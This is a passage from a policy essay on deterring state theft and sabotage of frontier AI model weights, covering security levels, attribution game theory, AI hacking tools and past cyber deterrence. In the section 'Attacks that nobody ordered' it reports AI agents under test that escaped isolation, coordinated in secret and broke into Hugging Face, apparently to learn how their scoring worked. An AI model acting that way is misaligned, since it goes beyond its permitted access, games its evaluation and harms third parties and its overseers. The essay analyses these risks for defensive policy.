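Governments could give AI companies more reason to invest in security by requiring it or paying for it. RAND has studied how regulators in the nuclear, chemical and health sectors get companies to comply with security standards. Thiergart suggests giving AI companies cheaper power or exemptions from building rules if they reach a certain security level. Her task force also wants companies to prepare now so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This would postpone most of the lost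 productivity, but a state that expected the switch would have a reason to steal what it could beforehand, or to hide an implant in the systems while they were easier to enter.

### The falling value of stolen weights

A company can also deter theft if stolen weights soon lose their value. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A thief that steals a newly released model therefore has about four months before it can download one as good. If copying the weights takes a month and getting them running takes another, the delay halves the thief's period of advantage to two months.

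Security that only slows a thief down can therefore do a lot to deter theft. Halving B deters as much as halving the chance of success. Under the limit of 100 kilobytes a second, an open-weight model would probably match the stolen one before the thief finished copying the file.

The four-month figure is an average, and it probably understates what a thief could gain in some cases. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and may never release them, so stealing an unreleased model gives a longer lead. Open-weight models may also trail by more in the skill the thief wants. A spy with lasting access can steal the next model too, so it matters less if any one model becomes outdated.

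A thief also needs chips to run stolen weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so occasional use is very cheap. But at that price, an AI agent producing 50 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $22 a day, and 100,000 of them would cost nearly $800 million a year. A state with few advanced chips might not be able to run that many at any price. It could still use the stolen model for a few valuable jobs, such as planning a cyber operation or designing a weapon, so a chip shortage lowers B most for thieves who want to use the model widely.

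A thief that uses a stolen model to do AI research keeps benefiting after a better model replaces it, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from AI research inside the companies that develop them, more than from serving customers. Suppose a stolen model doubles the speed of the thief's own research for four months. The thief gets eight months' worth of research done, and it keeps the extra progress even after a newer open-weight model replaces the stolen one. The gain would be smaller if the thief's researchers lacked the chips to run more experiments.

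A state could also turn a short advantage into a lasting one by using a stolen model to break into other countries' networks and keeping that access for years. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. If AI caused much of that fall, which the article describes as likely, even a few weeks with the best hacking model could be very valuable. The thief could also use the model to attack other AI companies in that time, so one successful theft would make the next more likely to succeed.

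Protecting model weights well may also lead spies to target the methods behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because someone can pass on some insights in a brief conversation or by showing a colleague a screen. An insight can also improve many future models, so it may stay valuable for longer than the weights. RAND thinks the problem is manageable and that most frontier developers may already take the more basic precautions. But a company that protects only its weights may deter their theft without much reducing what a rival learns.

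### Making sabotage less useful

The benefit of sabotage depends mostly on how much time the victim loses. AI companies already have good reason to recover quickly, because hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. They describe a technique called dynamic replay, in which the remaining machines redo only the lost part of a calculation instead of going back to the last checkpoint. An attacker who disables a few machines might then delay the training run by only minutes. A company would need spare computing capacity elsewhere to recover quickly from an attack on the building or its power supply.

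Corruption is harder to deal with because the run appears to continue normally. Faulty chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, so operators screen hardware and repeat calculations to find them. The same checks might catch some deliberate tampering. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also began signing its internal data traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. These measures make it harder for a saboteur to swap or alter a model unnoticed, but they would not reveal that someone had poisoned the data before training began.

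Some protections against sabotage make theft easier, and some protections against theft make sabotage easier. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a checkpoint is both a means of recovery and a portable copy of the model. Each extra backup therefore gives a thief another target. Keeping the weights in a single building makes them easier to guard, but one drone strike could then do more damage. A company needs to consider whether it has more to fear from theft or sabotage when choosing protections.

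### Whether visible defences deter

Defences deter only an attacker who knows about them, but a company that publishes the details also helps anyone planning to get around them. Anthropic removes parts of its public roadmap partly for this reason. A general claim to be secure reveals less, but it is unconvincing because a poorly defended company would say the same.

An independent certificate could solve part of this problem. IAPS wants a security standard for AI data centres so that companies can credibly show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. Foreign intelligence services would also see the certificate, which need not reveal how the defences work, but they might still prefer to test the security themselves.

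A state can find out cheaply whether an attack will work. RAND notes that intelligence services develop hacking tools and infrastructure in advance and use them in many operations, so one more attempt costs far less than the full price of those tools. In the earlier example, an attacker gets through four layers of defence about one time in 16. If each attempt costs 2 and success is worth 100, the attacker spends 32 on average to succeed and comes out well ahead. The defence makes the theft slower and more expensive but doesn't deter it, and the attacker may learn something from each failure.

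A good reputation for security alone probably wouldn't stop a state from attacking a frontier AI company. IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, which states attack despite knowing they are well defended. This evidence is not conclusive, because those systems hold unusually valuable secrets and nobody can count the attacks that intelligence services considered and dropped.

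A failed attack hurts the attacker more if the victim detects it. An intelligence service that uses a secret software flaw risks losing it, because the victim may report the flaw and the supplier may then fix it for everyone. One failed theft could therefore spoil several unrelated operations that rely on the same flaw, especially if AI companies shared what they found with each other and with governments. But the service loses nothing if nobody notices the attempt, and RAND says most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

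Visible security is more likely to deter criminals than states, because criminals can look for an easier victim. A state may look for an easier victim too if several companies have models of similar quality, since it needs only one of them. The least secure company then determines how hard it is to steal a frontier model, and better security at the others mostly changes which company the state attacks.

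Denial is most likely to deter a state when it forces the state to choose between targets. By RAND's definitions, leading states can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If every company with a frontier model reached SL4, a state would have to use one of its top-priority operations to steal the weights, and give up a chance to spy on, say, a rival's nuclear forces. Losing that chance could raise C far above the price of the tools. A state would probably accept the loss for a model that could transform its own AI research, but not if it could download an equally good model for free four months later.

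## Identifying the attacker

Fear of punishment may still deter a state that expects to get past a company's defences, but only if the state thinks the victim can find out who attacked. According to Nye, poor attribution weakens punishment much more than it weakens denial, entanglement or norms. In the earlier examples, the assumed identification rates were 80% for thieves and 60% for saboteurs. Both figures may be far too high for an attack that a skilled intelligence service wants to hide.

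### From noticing an attack to proving who did it

To attribute an attack, the victim has to notice that something has happened, recognise it as an attack rather than a fault, identify the culprit, and prove the culprit's guilt to allies, courts or the public.

When model weights are stolen, noticing the theft is the step at which the victim is most likely to fail. The original weights stay in place, so the company has to find traces of the copying, such as a strange login or a large outgoing transfer. If it does catch someone sending the weights to an outside server, it will seldom mistake this for a technical fault.

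With covert sabotage, the hard step is recognising the attack. Engineers notice when a training run crashes, but Guo and Tomlinson found that hardware failures are routine in the largest data centres, so many crashes have innocent causes. Edwards (2017) points out that attackers can disguise an attack as an accident or incompetence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts how Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or saboteurs at home. European researchers eventually found the virus because it had spread to computers around the world.

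Suppose a training run has one ordinary failure a day for 90 days, and a saboteur causes three more. A test flags 90% of sabotage but also 5% of ordinary faults. On average it flags 2.7 acts of sabotage and 4.5 ordinary faults, so only 38% of flagged failures are sabotage. If saboteurs attack just one run in ten, the figure drops to about 6%. Engineers who blame the hardware will usually be right, which a saboteur can exploit.

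Even a victim that recognises an attack may blame the wrong party. In 1998, the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators first suspected Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Proof can take longer still. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony, outside experts doubted it until the FBI produced more evidence, according to Edwards. In the Ding case, prosecutors proved that Ding took Google's files but did not convince the judge that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that knowing who attacked is not enough for deterrence by punishment, because one operation can serve several purposes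 and investigators need time to work out which.

The table multiplies invented probabilities for the first three steps. Proof is separate because it mostly affects whether a government that knows who the attacker is feels able to respond.

| Step | Theft of weights | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something happened | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Recognising it as an attack | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Identifying the culprit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
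| All three | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With these figures, the thief's expected loss falls from 14 to 5, compared with an expected gain of 40. The saboteur's expected loss falls from 118 to 54, which is still enough to deter it. But deterrence would fail if the company recognised fewer than about one in six acts of sabotage as such.

### Deterrence with several suspects

These calculations treat the chance of attribution as fixed. Baliga and his co-authors use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to show that this chance also depends on what other attackers are doing.

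Their model has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity, and it decides whether to strike. The defender then sees an unreliable signal, such as the location of a server or the style of the malicious code. It may miss a real attack, see an attack that never happened or suspect the wrong attacker. It wants to punish the guilty party but loses by punishing an innocent one. The two decisions follow simple rules:

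The defender retaliates against a suspect if β > 1 − y

An attacker strikes if x > R₁ − R₀

Here β is the defender's confidence that the suspect is guilty, and y is the defender's gain from retaliating, on a scale where the loss from punishing an innocent party is 1. If y is 0.25, the defender needs more than 75% confidence. The attacker's benefit is x, on a scale where the loss from suffering retaliation is 1. R₁ is the attacker's chance of suffering retaliation if it attacks, and R₀ is its chance if nobody attacks. A state that faces a 60% chance of punishment for attacking and a 20% chance from false alarms is deterred only by the 40-point difference. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as well as harming the innocent.

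Suppose that states A and B have equal opportunities to break into an AI company, and that the evidence points to B after 60% of B's attacks and 20% of A's. If both attack equally often, B is guilty in 75% of the cases where the evidence points to it. A government that requires 70% confidence before punishing a state will punish B. If A doubles its attacks, B is guilty in only 60% of such cases, and the government does not punish it. B can then increase its attacks by 56% before the government's confidence returns to 70%.

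Baliga and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack at least as often as before, because their attacks are more likely to be blamed on it. They therefore criticise American strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. Neglecting other attackers encourages them to attack more, which makes Chinese and Russian attacks harder to attribute. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* recommends retaliating aggressively when the evidence is good, while accepting that the United States can't punish every attack.

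An attacker can also imitate someone else. American officials say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate states that are already aggressive and easy to identify, because victims readily believe such states are guilty.

China is the obvious state for an attacker to imitate when targeting an American AI company. The security firm CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). That figure includes only attacks that somebody noticed and attributed. China's reputation also helps Chinese hackers, who can plausibly claim that somebody framed them. In the early 2000s, intruders took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force planning software in a campaign that investigators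 traced to addresses in China. The United States did not retaliate, which Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* blames on the difficulty of attribution.

The model assumes that a defender who is sure of the culprit wants to retaliate. Governments often hesitate for other reasons, so the model probably overstates what attribution alone achieves.

### When detecting more attacks weakens deterrence

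Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks look like someone else's work. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran improves its detection so that it never misses an Israeli attack, but the Israeli attacks it used to miss now appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

| What Iran sees | After an Israeli attack, old detection | After an Israeli attack, new detection | After a Saudi attack, either way |
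|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Evidence pointing to Israel | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each attacker is equally likely to get an opportunity to attack, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% confident of who attacked. With the old detection system, Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. Evidence pointing to Israel is then right 76% of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always right, so Iran retaliates against Saudi Arabia too.

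With the new detection, many of the attacks that look Saudi are really Israeli. If nobody changed their behaviour, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia would be right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating on the basis of it. With no retaliation to fear, Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which cuts Iran's confidence in its evidence against Israel to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating against Israel as well, so although it detects more attacks than before, both countries attack at every opportunity.

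Better detection weakens deterrence only under particular conditions. In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, and so does better detection if Iran can identify the attackers behind newly detected attacks as reliably as those behind the attacks it could already detect. Better monitoring that an AI company installs secretly can't embolden attackers until they find out about it.

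More precise evidence can also make attacks more likely. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. If they later see an attack from North Korean servers without that code, they may doubt that North Korea was responsible. In the numerical version, with only one possible attacker, the chance of an attack rises from 25% to 33% because the defender becomes less willing to act on its weaker evidence.

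An AI company should judge its monitoring partly by whether it helps identify intruders. An alarm that detects hundreds of break-ins but records nothing distinctive about them may make the government less willing to punish any of the suspects.

### Whether valuable targets make attackers easier to find

The political scientist Jon Lindsay is more optimistic, arguing in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution gets easier as targets become more valuable. A large operation takes more preparation and more time inside the victim's systems, so it leaves more evidence. Victims also investigate harder when they have more at stake. The many unsolved attacks on minor targets are therefore poor evidence about the risk of being identified after attacking a major one.

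Lindsay's argument fits a destructive attack on a training cluster well. The attacker would probably have to study the equipment, prepare special tools and get past several defences, and the owner and its government would spend heavily on finding out who did it. The argument fits slow, subtle corruption less well, because what looks like a bad batch of chips would not prompt a large investigation.

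Stealing even valuable model weights may not require a large operation, because one trusted employee might be able to copy them. Good security can make a large operation necessary. For instance, a strict limit on outgoing data would stretch the copying over months, and the thief would risk discovery throughout. Measures that make theft harder can therefore also make the thief easier to identify.

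*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese operation that supports Lindsay's view but also shows how slow attribution can be. The group, which the FBI calls QTFY, worked for a Chinese contractor whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. Its targets included NASA and the US Senate. In August 2026, the Justice Department seized web domains that it used, but by then the group had been active for eight years. A thief that expects to lead its rivals for a few months might accept the risk of being exposed eight years later.

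AI companies could speed up attribution by sharing evidence, since a trace that means little to one company may match an attack on another. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance for AI security. Companies may hesitate to share for the same reasons they hide breaches from the public.

### AI tools that many attackers share

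In 2026, cheap AI hacking tools made a sophisticated attack weaker evidence of a sophisticated attacker. One of these tools, ARTEX, turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands for AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task with little supervision. A developer released it in July for security testing and withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also said that the tool let people with little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026).

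Users of the AI hacking tool ARTEX range from ordinary criminals to suspected spies. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists two China-aligned groups and a South Korean gang whose alleged members police arrested. The FBI's alert about ARTEX names no government, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026). An investigator who finds ARTEX in an AI company's network has therefore learned very little about who put it there.

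ARTEX is easier to detect than to trace to a user. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes its traffic as noisy enough to trigger alerts, although its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. Security researchers also tested four AI hacking tools, including ARTEX, and found that each independently used the same disposable email service when it needed an account (Hackaday, 2026). Investigators have long identified hackers partly by their habits, but this habit comes from the software, so everyone who uses it leaves the same trace. A company that learns to spot such traces will detect more attacks without knowing much more about who is behind them, which puts it dangerously close to Iran's position in the model.

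A breach at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2026 shows how hard it is to identify an attacker. Hackaday cites reports that the intruders probably used ARTEX and that early signs pointed to China, but no official had publicly named a culprit. The breached system was unclassified, so the case is only a weak test of Lindsay's claim about valuable targets.

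Lee argues that AI makes Chinese operations harder to trace and punish, because the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of them. In July, attackers used up to eight AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems over four days. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm that described the attack could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion but did not name its source.

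A model provider's records can help identify an attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that hackers had used its models in a spying campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Uren, 2025). Just Security says the campaign came to light only because the hackers used a proprietary model, which let Anthropic see what they were doing. If they had run an open-weight model on their own chips, no provider would have had those records.

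Lee is probably right that investigators are losing an important source of evidence, but the loss affects more than Chinese operations. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, and the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common choice among attackers using ARTEX. If criminals and spies from many countries use DeepSeek, finding it in an attack is weak evidence that China was responsible. A government that treated it as strong evidence would make it easier for others to frame China.

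AI tools can also expose their users. In November 2026, an attacker used one to publish malicious versions of a Microsoft software package. The tool reported its progress to a public web address, which let the security firm Wiz watch part of the operation. More careful groups may avoid such mistakes. According to Lawfare, the security firm Bitdefender found that the espionage group SilkParasite used AI to help build its tools and regularly changed its servers and file names, which made its operations harder to link. AI may therefore help investigators most against careless attackers, who are not the most likely to steal a frontier model.

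### Attacks that nobody ordered

Investigators may also trace an attack to its source and find that no person decided to launch it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. According to Lawfare, the agents ran on a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had probably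 carried it out until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

An outsider could easily have mistaken the break-in for a state's work. Hundreds of agents coordinated against an important AI platform, and investigators might reasonably have assumed that only a well-staffed intelligence service could organise that. They might also have asked who would gain from it, but *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that reasoning from motive produces false accusations because so many parties have a motive. It would have been especially misleading here, since hardly anyone would have guessed that the attackers wanted to understand how a test was scored.

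The danger would be greater if a Chinese company's agents broke into an American AI company, or the reverse. The attack would come from a rival country's computers, and the rival's government would have an obvious reason to want what the victim had. That government could truthfully deny ordering the attack, but a guilty government would also deny it.

Detailed records could help an innocent government show that it was not responsible. OpenAI had records of what its agents did, and METR independently examined their behaviour. Chinese and American companies might each refuse to give the other country's investigators that kind of access. In other cases there may be no provider to ask, because people can run open-weight models privately without keeping records. Lawfare's newsletter expects these models to be capable of similar hacking before long.

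Threats of punishment work on someone deciding whether to attack. There is little reason to think that the threat of government sanctions would stop an AI agent that is trying to understand its test. But the company running the agent decides how carefully to contain it, and a threat can influence that decision. Suppose better containment costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a break-in from 10% to 1%. The better containment saves the company money only if it expects a break-in to cost it more than about $560 million. If investigators would trace only half of such break-ins to the company, the penalty would have to exceed about $1.1 billion.

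Accidental break-ins by AI agents also give deliberate attackers an excuse. If a country's spies break into foreign AI companies nine times as often as its stray AI agents do, a victim that traces a break-in to that country can be 90% confident that someone ordered it. If spies and stray agents break in equally often, the victim can be only 50% confident. A government that requires 75% confidence before it retaliates would then need further evidence of an order, so a guilty state could avoid retaliation by blaming an AI agent.

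A victim could remove this excuse by holding states responsible for every attack by their companies' agents, whether or not anyone ordered it. That would give governments a strong reason to supervise AI companies. But if the victim punished accidents as harshly as deliberate attacks, a state that expected punishment for accidents anyway would have less to lose by ordering an attack. In the model, R₀ would rise towards R₁.

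A milder penalty for accidents would preserve more of the difference, especially if it applied only when the company quickly opened its records. A state that had ordered an attack would then have a reason to forge records of an accident, so investigators would need to be able to tell genuine records from forged ones.

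## Whether threats of punishment have worked in cyber conflict

Identifying an attacker deters nobody unless punishment is likely to follow. Governments have threatened and punished foreign hackers for more than a decade, so researchers can check whether the threats changed states' behavior.

States break into each other's networks constantly, mostly to spy, but they rarely destroy anything. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, counts 272 major cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Just under 15% were attempts to damage or destroy part of the target's networks or functions. The rest were espionage or short disruptions, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stops working. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) finds the same pattern in the West, where Russian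 and Chinese hackers keep targeting critical infrastructure but no country has suffered a catastrophic nationwide attack.

Whether this counts as a success for deterrence depends on the standard. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Nye points out that nuclear deterrence aims to prevent every attack, while governments accept that they can deter only some crime. He thinks much of cyber conflict is closer to crime. Continued hacking doesn't prove that sanctions deter nobody, any more than continued burglary proves that about prisons.

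### Three explanations of restraint

Scholars explain the rarity of destruction in three ways, and only one of them relies mainly on punishment.

According to the threshold explanation, states fear punishment for serious damage but not for spying or minor disruption, so they stay below the level at which they expect a harsh response. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* suggests that major states may be easier to deter from destroying an electricity grid than from lesser acts, and notes that the United States has reserved the right to respond with any weapon it chooses. In *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, Mauslein (2014) found some early statistical support for this explanation in data on cyber threats from 1990 onwards, concluding that rivals may avoid serious attacks on each other because they worry about escalation. However, his data end before most of the best-known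 state operations.

The weak-tools explanation is that cyber attacks are a poor way to hurt or coerce another state, so states have little reason to try. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan developed it in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) and *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A bomb can destroy many kinds of target, but a destructive program often works on only one kind of system. Stuxnet reached computers around the world but damaged only the centrifuges at Natanz, because its makers had reportedly written it for one model of Siemens controller. The attacker also needs access to the target, which can take months to gain and can be lost after a single software update. In 2019 the head of US Cyber Command, General Paul Nakasone, said that a guided bomb stays useful for five to fifteen years, while his cyber capabilities rarely last six months.

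The need for secrecy weakens threats of cyber retaliation. *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) notes that a government can't reveal how it would strike back without helping the other side fix the vulnerability it would exploit. A victim could use military force instead, but Borghard and Lonergan found only two examples, neither against a state: the American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019.

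The constant-contact explanation comes from Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who think deterrence is the wrong framework for most cyber conflict. Deterrence assumes that rivals normally leave each other alone and that a threat can keep them apart. But networks are interconnected, so rivals can always reach each other and always have something to gain by acting. According to Lonergan (2022), Fischerkeller expects rivals to work out through repeated contact what each will tolerate, which he calls tacit bargaining. The result is an "agreed competition" with understood limits. Supporters of this view still expect ordinary deterrence to work against a cyber attack as damaging as an armed attack, according to Hurel and Mott. They therefore partly agree with the threshold explanation.

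In *Policy Roundtable Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, Jon Lindsay explains the constant contact in cyber conflict more simply, as espionage. Hackers resemble earlier spies because they do the same job, and threats of punishment have never stopped spying.

| Explanation | Why states rarely destroy | What could end the restraint | What happens to theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | They fear a harsh response | A war, or a victim unable or unwilling to respond | It continues below the threshold |
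| Weak tools | Destruction takes long preparation and achieves little | Tools that work quickly and reliably | It continues, because hacking is a good way to copy files |
| Constant contact | Rivals have settled on tacit limits | A rival that gains more by breaking them | It continues until the victim removes the openings |

All three explanations predict continued theft, so its persistence is little help in choosing between them. Comparing victims that can hit back with victims that can't is more useful. In December 2015 and December 2016, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attacks. Nobody has done this to the United States, although journalists have reported Russian malware in its grid. That fits the threshold explanation, since Ukraine could do much less to Russia in return than the United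 States could. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, and the power came back within hours both times, as the weak-tools explanation predicts.

The explanations differ more in what they predict. If fear of punishment restrains states, better hacking tools should make little difference as long as victims can still identify the attacker. But if states hold back because destructive attacks are difficult, AI that quickly finds flaws and writes attack programs could remove much of the restraint, whatever governments threaten.

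### Evidence from large datasets

Valeriano and Jensen, with Ryan Maness, built a dataset of publicly documented cyber operations between rival states, which records whether the target made a concession and whether it retaliated. Only 11 of the 272 operations (4%) produced even a temporary political concession. Most of those 11 were multiyear American campaigns against Chinese or Russian spying, and in every case the attacker also used other means, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats.

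*Cyber Strategy*, a book by the same three scholars, gives an earlier figure, reporting that 5.7% of 192 operations won a concession. That is also 11 operations, so the 80 operations added in the longer dataset seem to have won no concessions, unless the researchers reclassified some cases.

Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*, a review of the book, calls the 5.7% concession rate misleading because most of these operations were not meant to win concessions. A spy who steals a design, for example, is after the design itself. The objection is fair, and it limits what the figure can show about deterrence. A low concession rate suggests that hacking a state seldom makes it give in, but it doesn't show that the threat of sanctions fails to deter a state from hacking.

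The retaliation figures are more useful, because an attacker could judge from them what response to expect. Victims responded with a cyber operation of their own within a year in 89 of the 272 cases, about one in three. Of those responses, 54 were low-level, such as defacing a website. Another 25 involved American counter-operations against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. In the remaining ten cases, under 4% of all 272, a victim other than the United States gave more than a low-level response.

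The theft example assumed that a victim who identified the thief would respond 30% of the time. The one-in-three rate is close to that, but it probably overstates how often victims respond to theft, because espionage drew few escalating responses. However, the rate excludes sanctions and indictments, which governments often use instead of hacking back.

These numbers are consistent with rivals knowing roughly what to expect from each other. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites. Valeriano and Jensen interpret this as a substitute for far more dangerous military action. If they are right, hacking can calm a crisis by giving an angry government a milder way to respond. But *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that this effect depends on geopolitical conditions, so a calm record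 from 2000 to 2016 may not predict behaviour in a severe crisis.

Some governments hope to deter attacks by displaying their strength, for instance by announcing a new military cyber command. Kostyuk (2021), in *Deterrence in the Cyber Realm*, studies this with a mathematical model in which an attacker doesn't know how strong the defender is. She finds that middle powers can deter some damaging attacks with such public institutions, but only if the institutions can hurt the attacker.

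In Kostyuk's model, the display also leaves both weak and strong states with less real capacity than they could have had. Weak states spend too much on public institutions to look strong, and strong states spend too much to avoid being mistaken for weak ones. Kostyuk illustrates the model with cases of election interference, which show that it is plausible but not how often such displays work.

*Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (Akoto, 2026) examines why some states keep hacking year after year, using records of cyber incidents linked to each state from 2000 to 2020. States with low or middling capabilities seldom become persistent attackers, because sustained hacking requires a large initial investment in people, tools and organisation. Highly capable states are much more likely to become persistent attackers and, once they have, significantly less likely to stop.

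Akoto's finding gives little reason to hope that sanctions will close down a foreign hacking programme. Once a government has paid for a cyber unit, each further operation costs it relatively little, and the unit's officers have careers to protect. But Akoto measures only whether states remain active, and a state that switched from stealing trade secrets to spying on foreign ministries would still count as active, so his finding doesn't show whether threats can protect particular targets. The closest thing to a test of that came in 2015.

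### The 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The agreement did not prohibit ordinary espionage against governments and armed forces. It is the closest precedent for deterring the theft of model weights, because the United States was trying to stop a capable state from copying valuable files that belonged to private companies.

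The United States had been increasing pressure on China for more than two years. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published evidence that a Chinese army unit had spent years stealing companies' secrets. In May 2014 prosecutors indicted five officers from that unit, the first American charges against foreign government personnel for commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions against hackers. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that September, news outlets reported that the administration was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies and individuals.

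Hacking by Chinese groups then appeared to fall sharply. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security firm that had bought Mandiant, covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It reports 262 network break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

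FireEye concluded that the agreement was one of several causes, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before it. This timing does little to weaken the case that punishment worked, since prosecutors had indicted the five officers just before the decline began. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and later ran FireEye, attributed the decline to embarrassment over the 2013 report, the indictments and the threat of sanctions, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

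The threat of sanctions may also have sped up the decline. The monthly count fell by about two a month between April 2014 and July 2015, then by about three and a half a month until May 2016. At the earlier pace, the count for May 2016 would have been about 20 instead of fewer than five. Reuters reports that the steepest drop came in the summer before the agreement, as the threat of sanctions grew. FireEye suggests, more cynically, that China may have paused its hacking to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

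Changes inside China could explain much of the decline without any American threat. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. If some military hackers had been stealing secrets for private profit, the crackdown would have reduced theft whatever the United States did. The main reorganisation of the army's cyber forces came on 31 December 2015, too late to explain the start of the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign began early enough to do so.

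The figures for other countries also suggest that American threats were not the only cause. About 30% of the compromises hit organisations outside the United States. The total fell from over 70 to under five, so hacking in those countries must have fallen too, even though most of them had not threatened China. But security firms saw Chinese groups turning towards political and military targets in places such as Russia, Japan and South Korea, which suggests that some hackers had been reassigned.

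Better concealment could also explain some of the fall in known intrusions. FireEye describes one group that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them, and some of the new tools included ways of avoiding detection. If Chinese intrusions had become half as likely to be noticed, a 90% fall in known intrusions would mean a real fall of 80%. If they had become a fifth as likely, the real fall would be 50%. Concealment could explain the whole fall only if intrusions had become a tenth as likely to be noticed, which seems unlikely over two years.

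The figures for the final months are the least reliable. FireEye's count, published in June 2016, could not include intrusions from that spring that nobody had noticed yet. Because skilled intruders often stay hidden for years, the May 2016 figure was almost certainly too low.

Hacking continued even at the low point. FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three of these groups broke into the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye saw no data theft in those four cases, but the intruders might have been preparing for it, or might have taken files without FireEye noticing.

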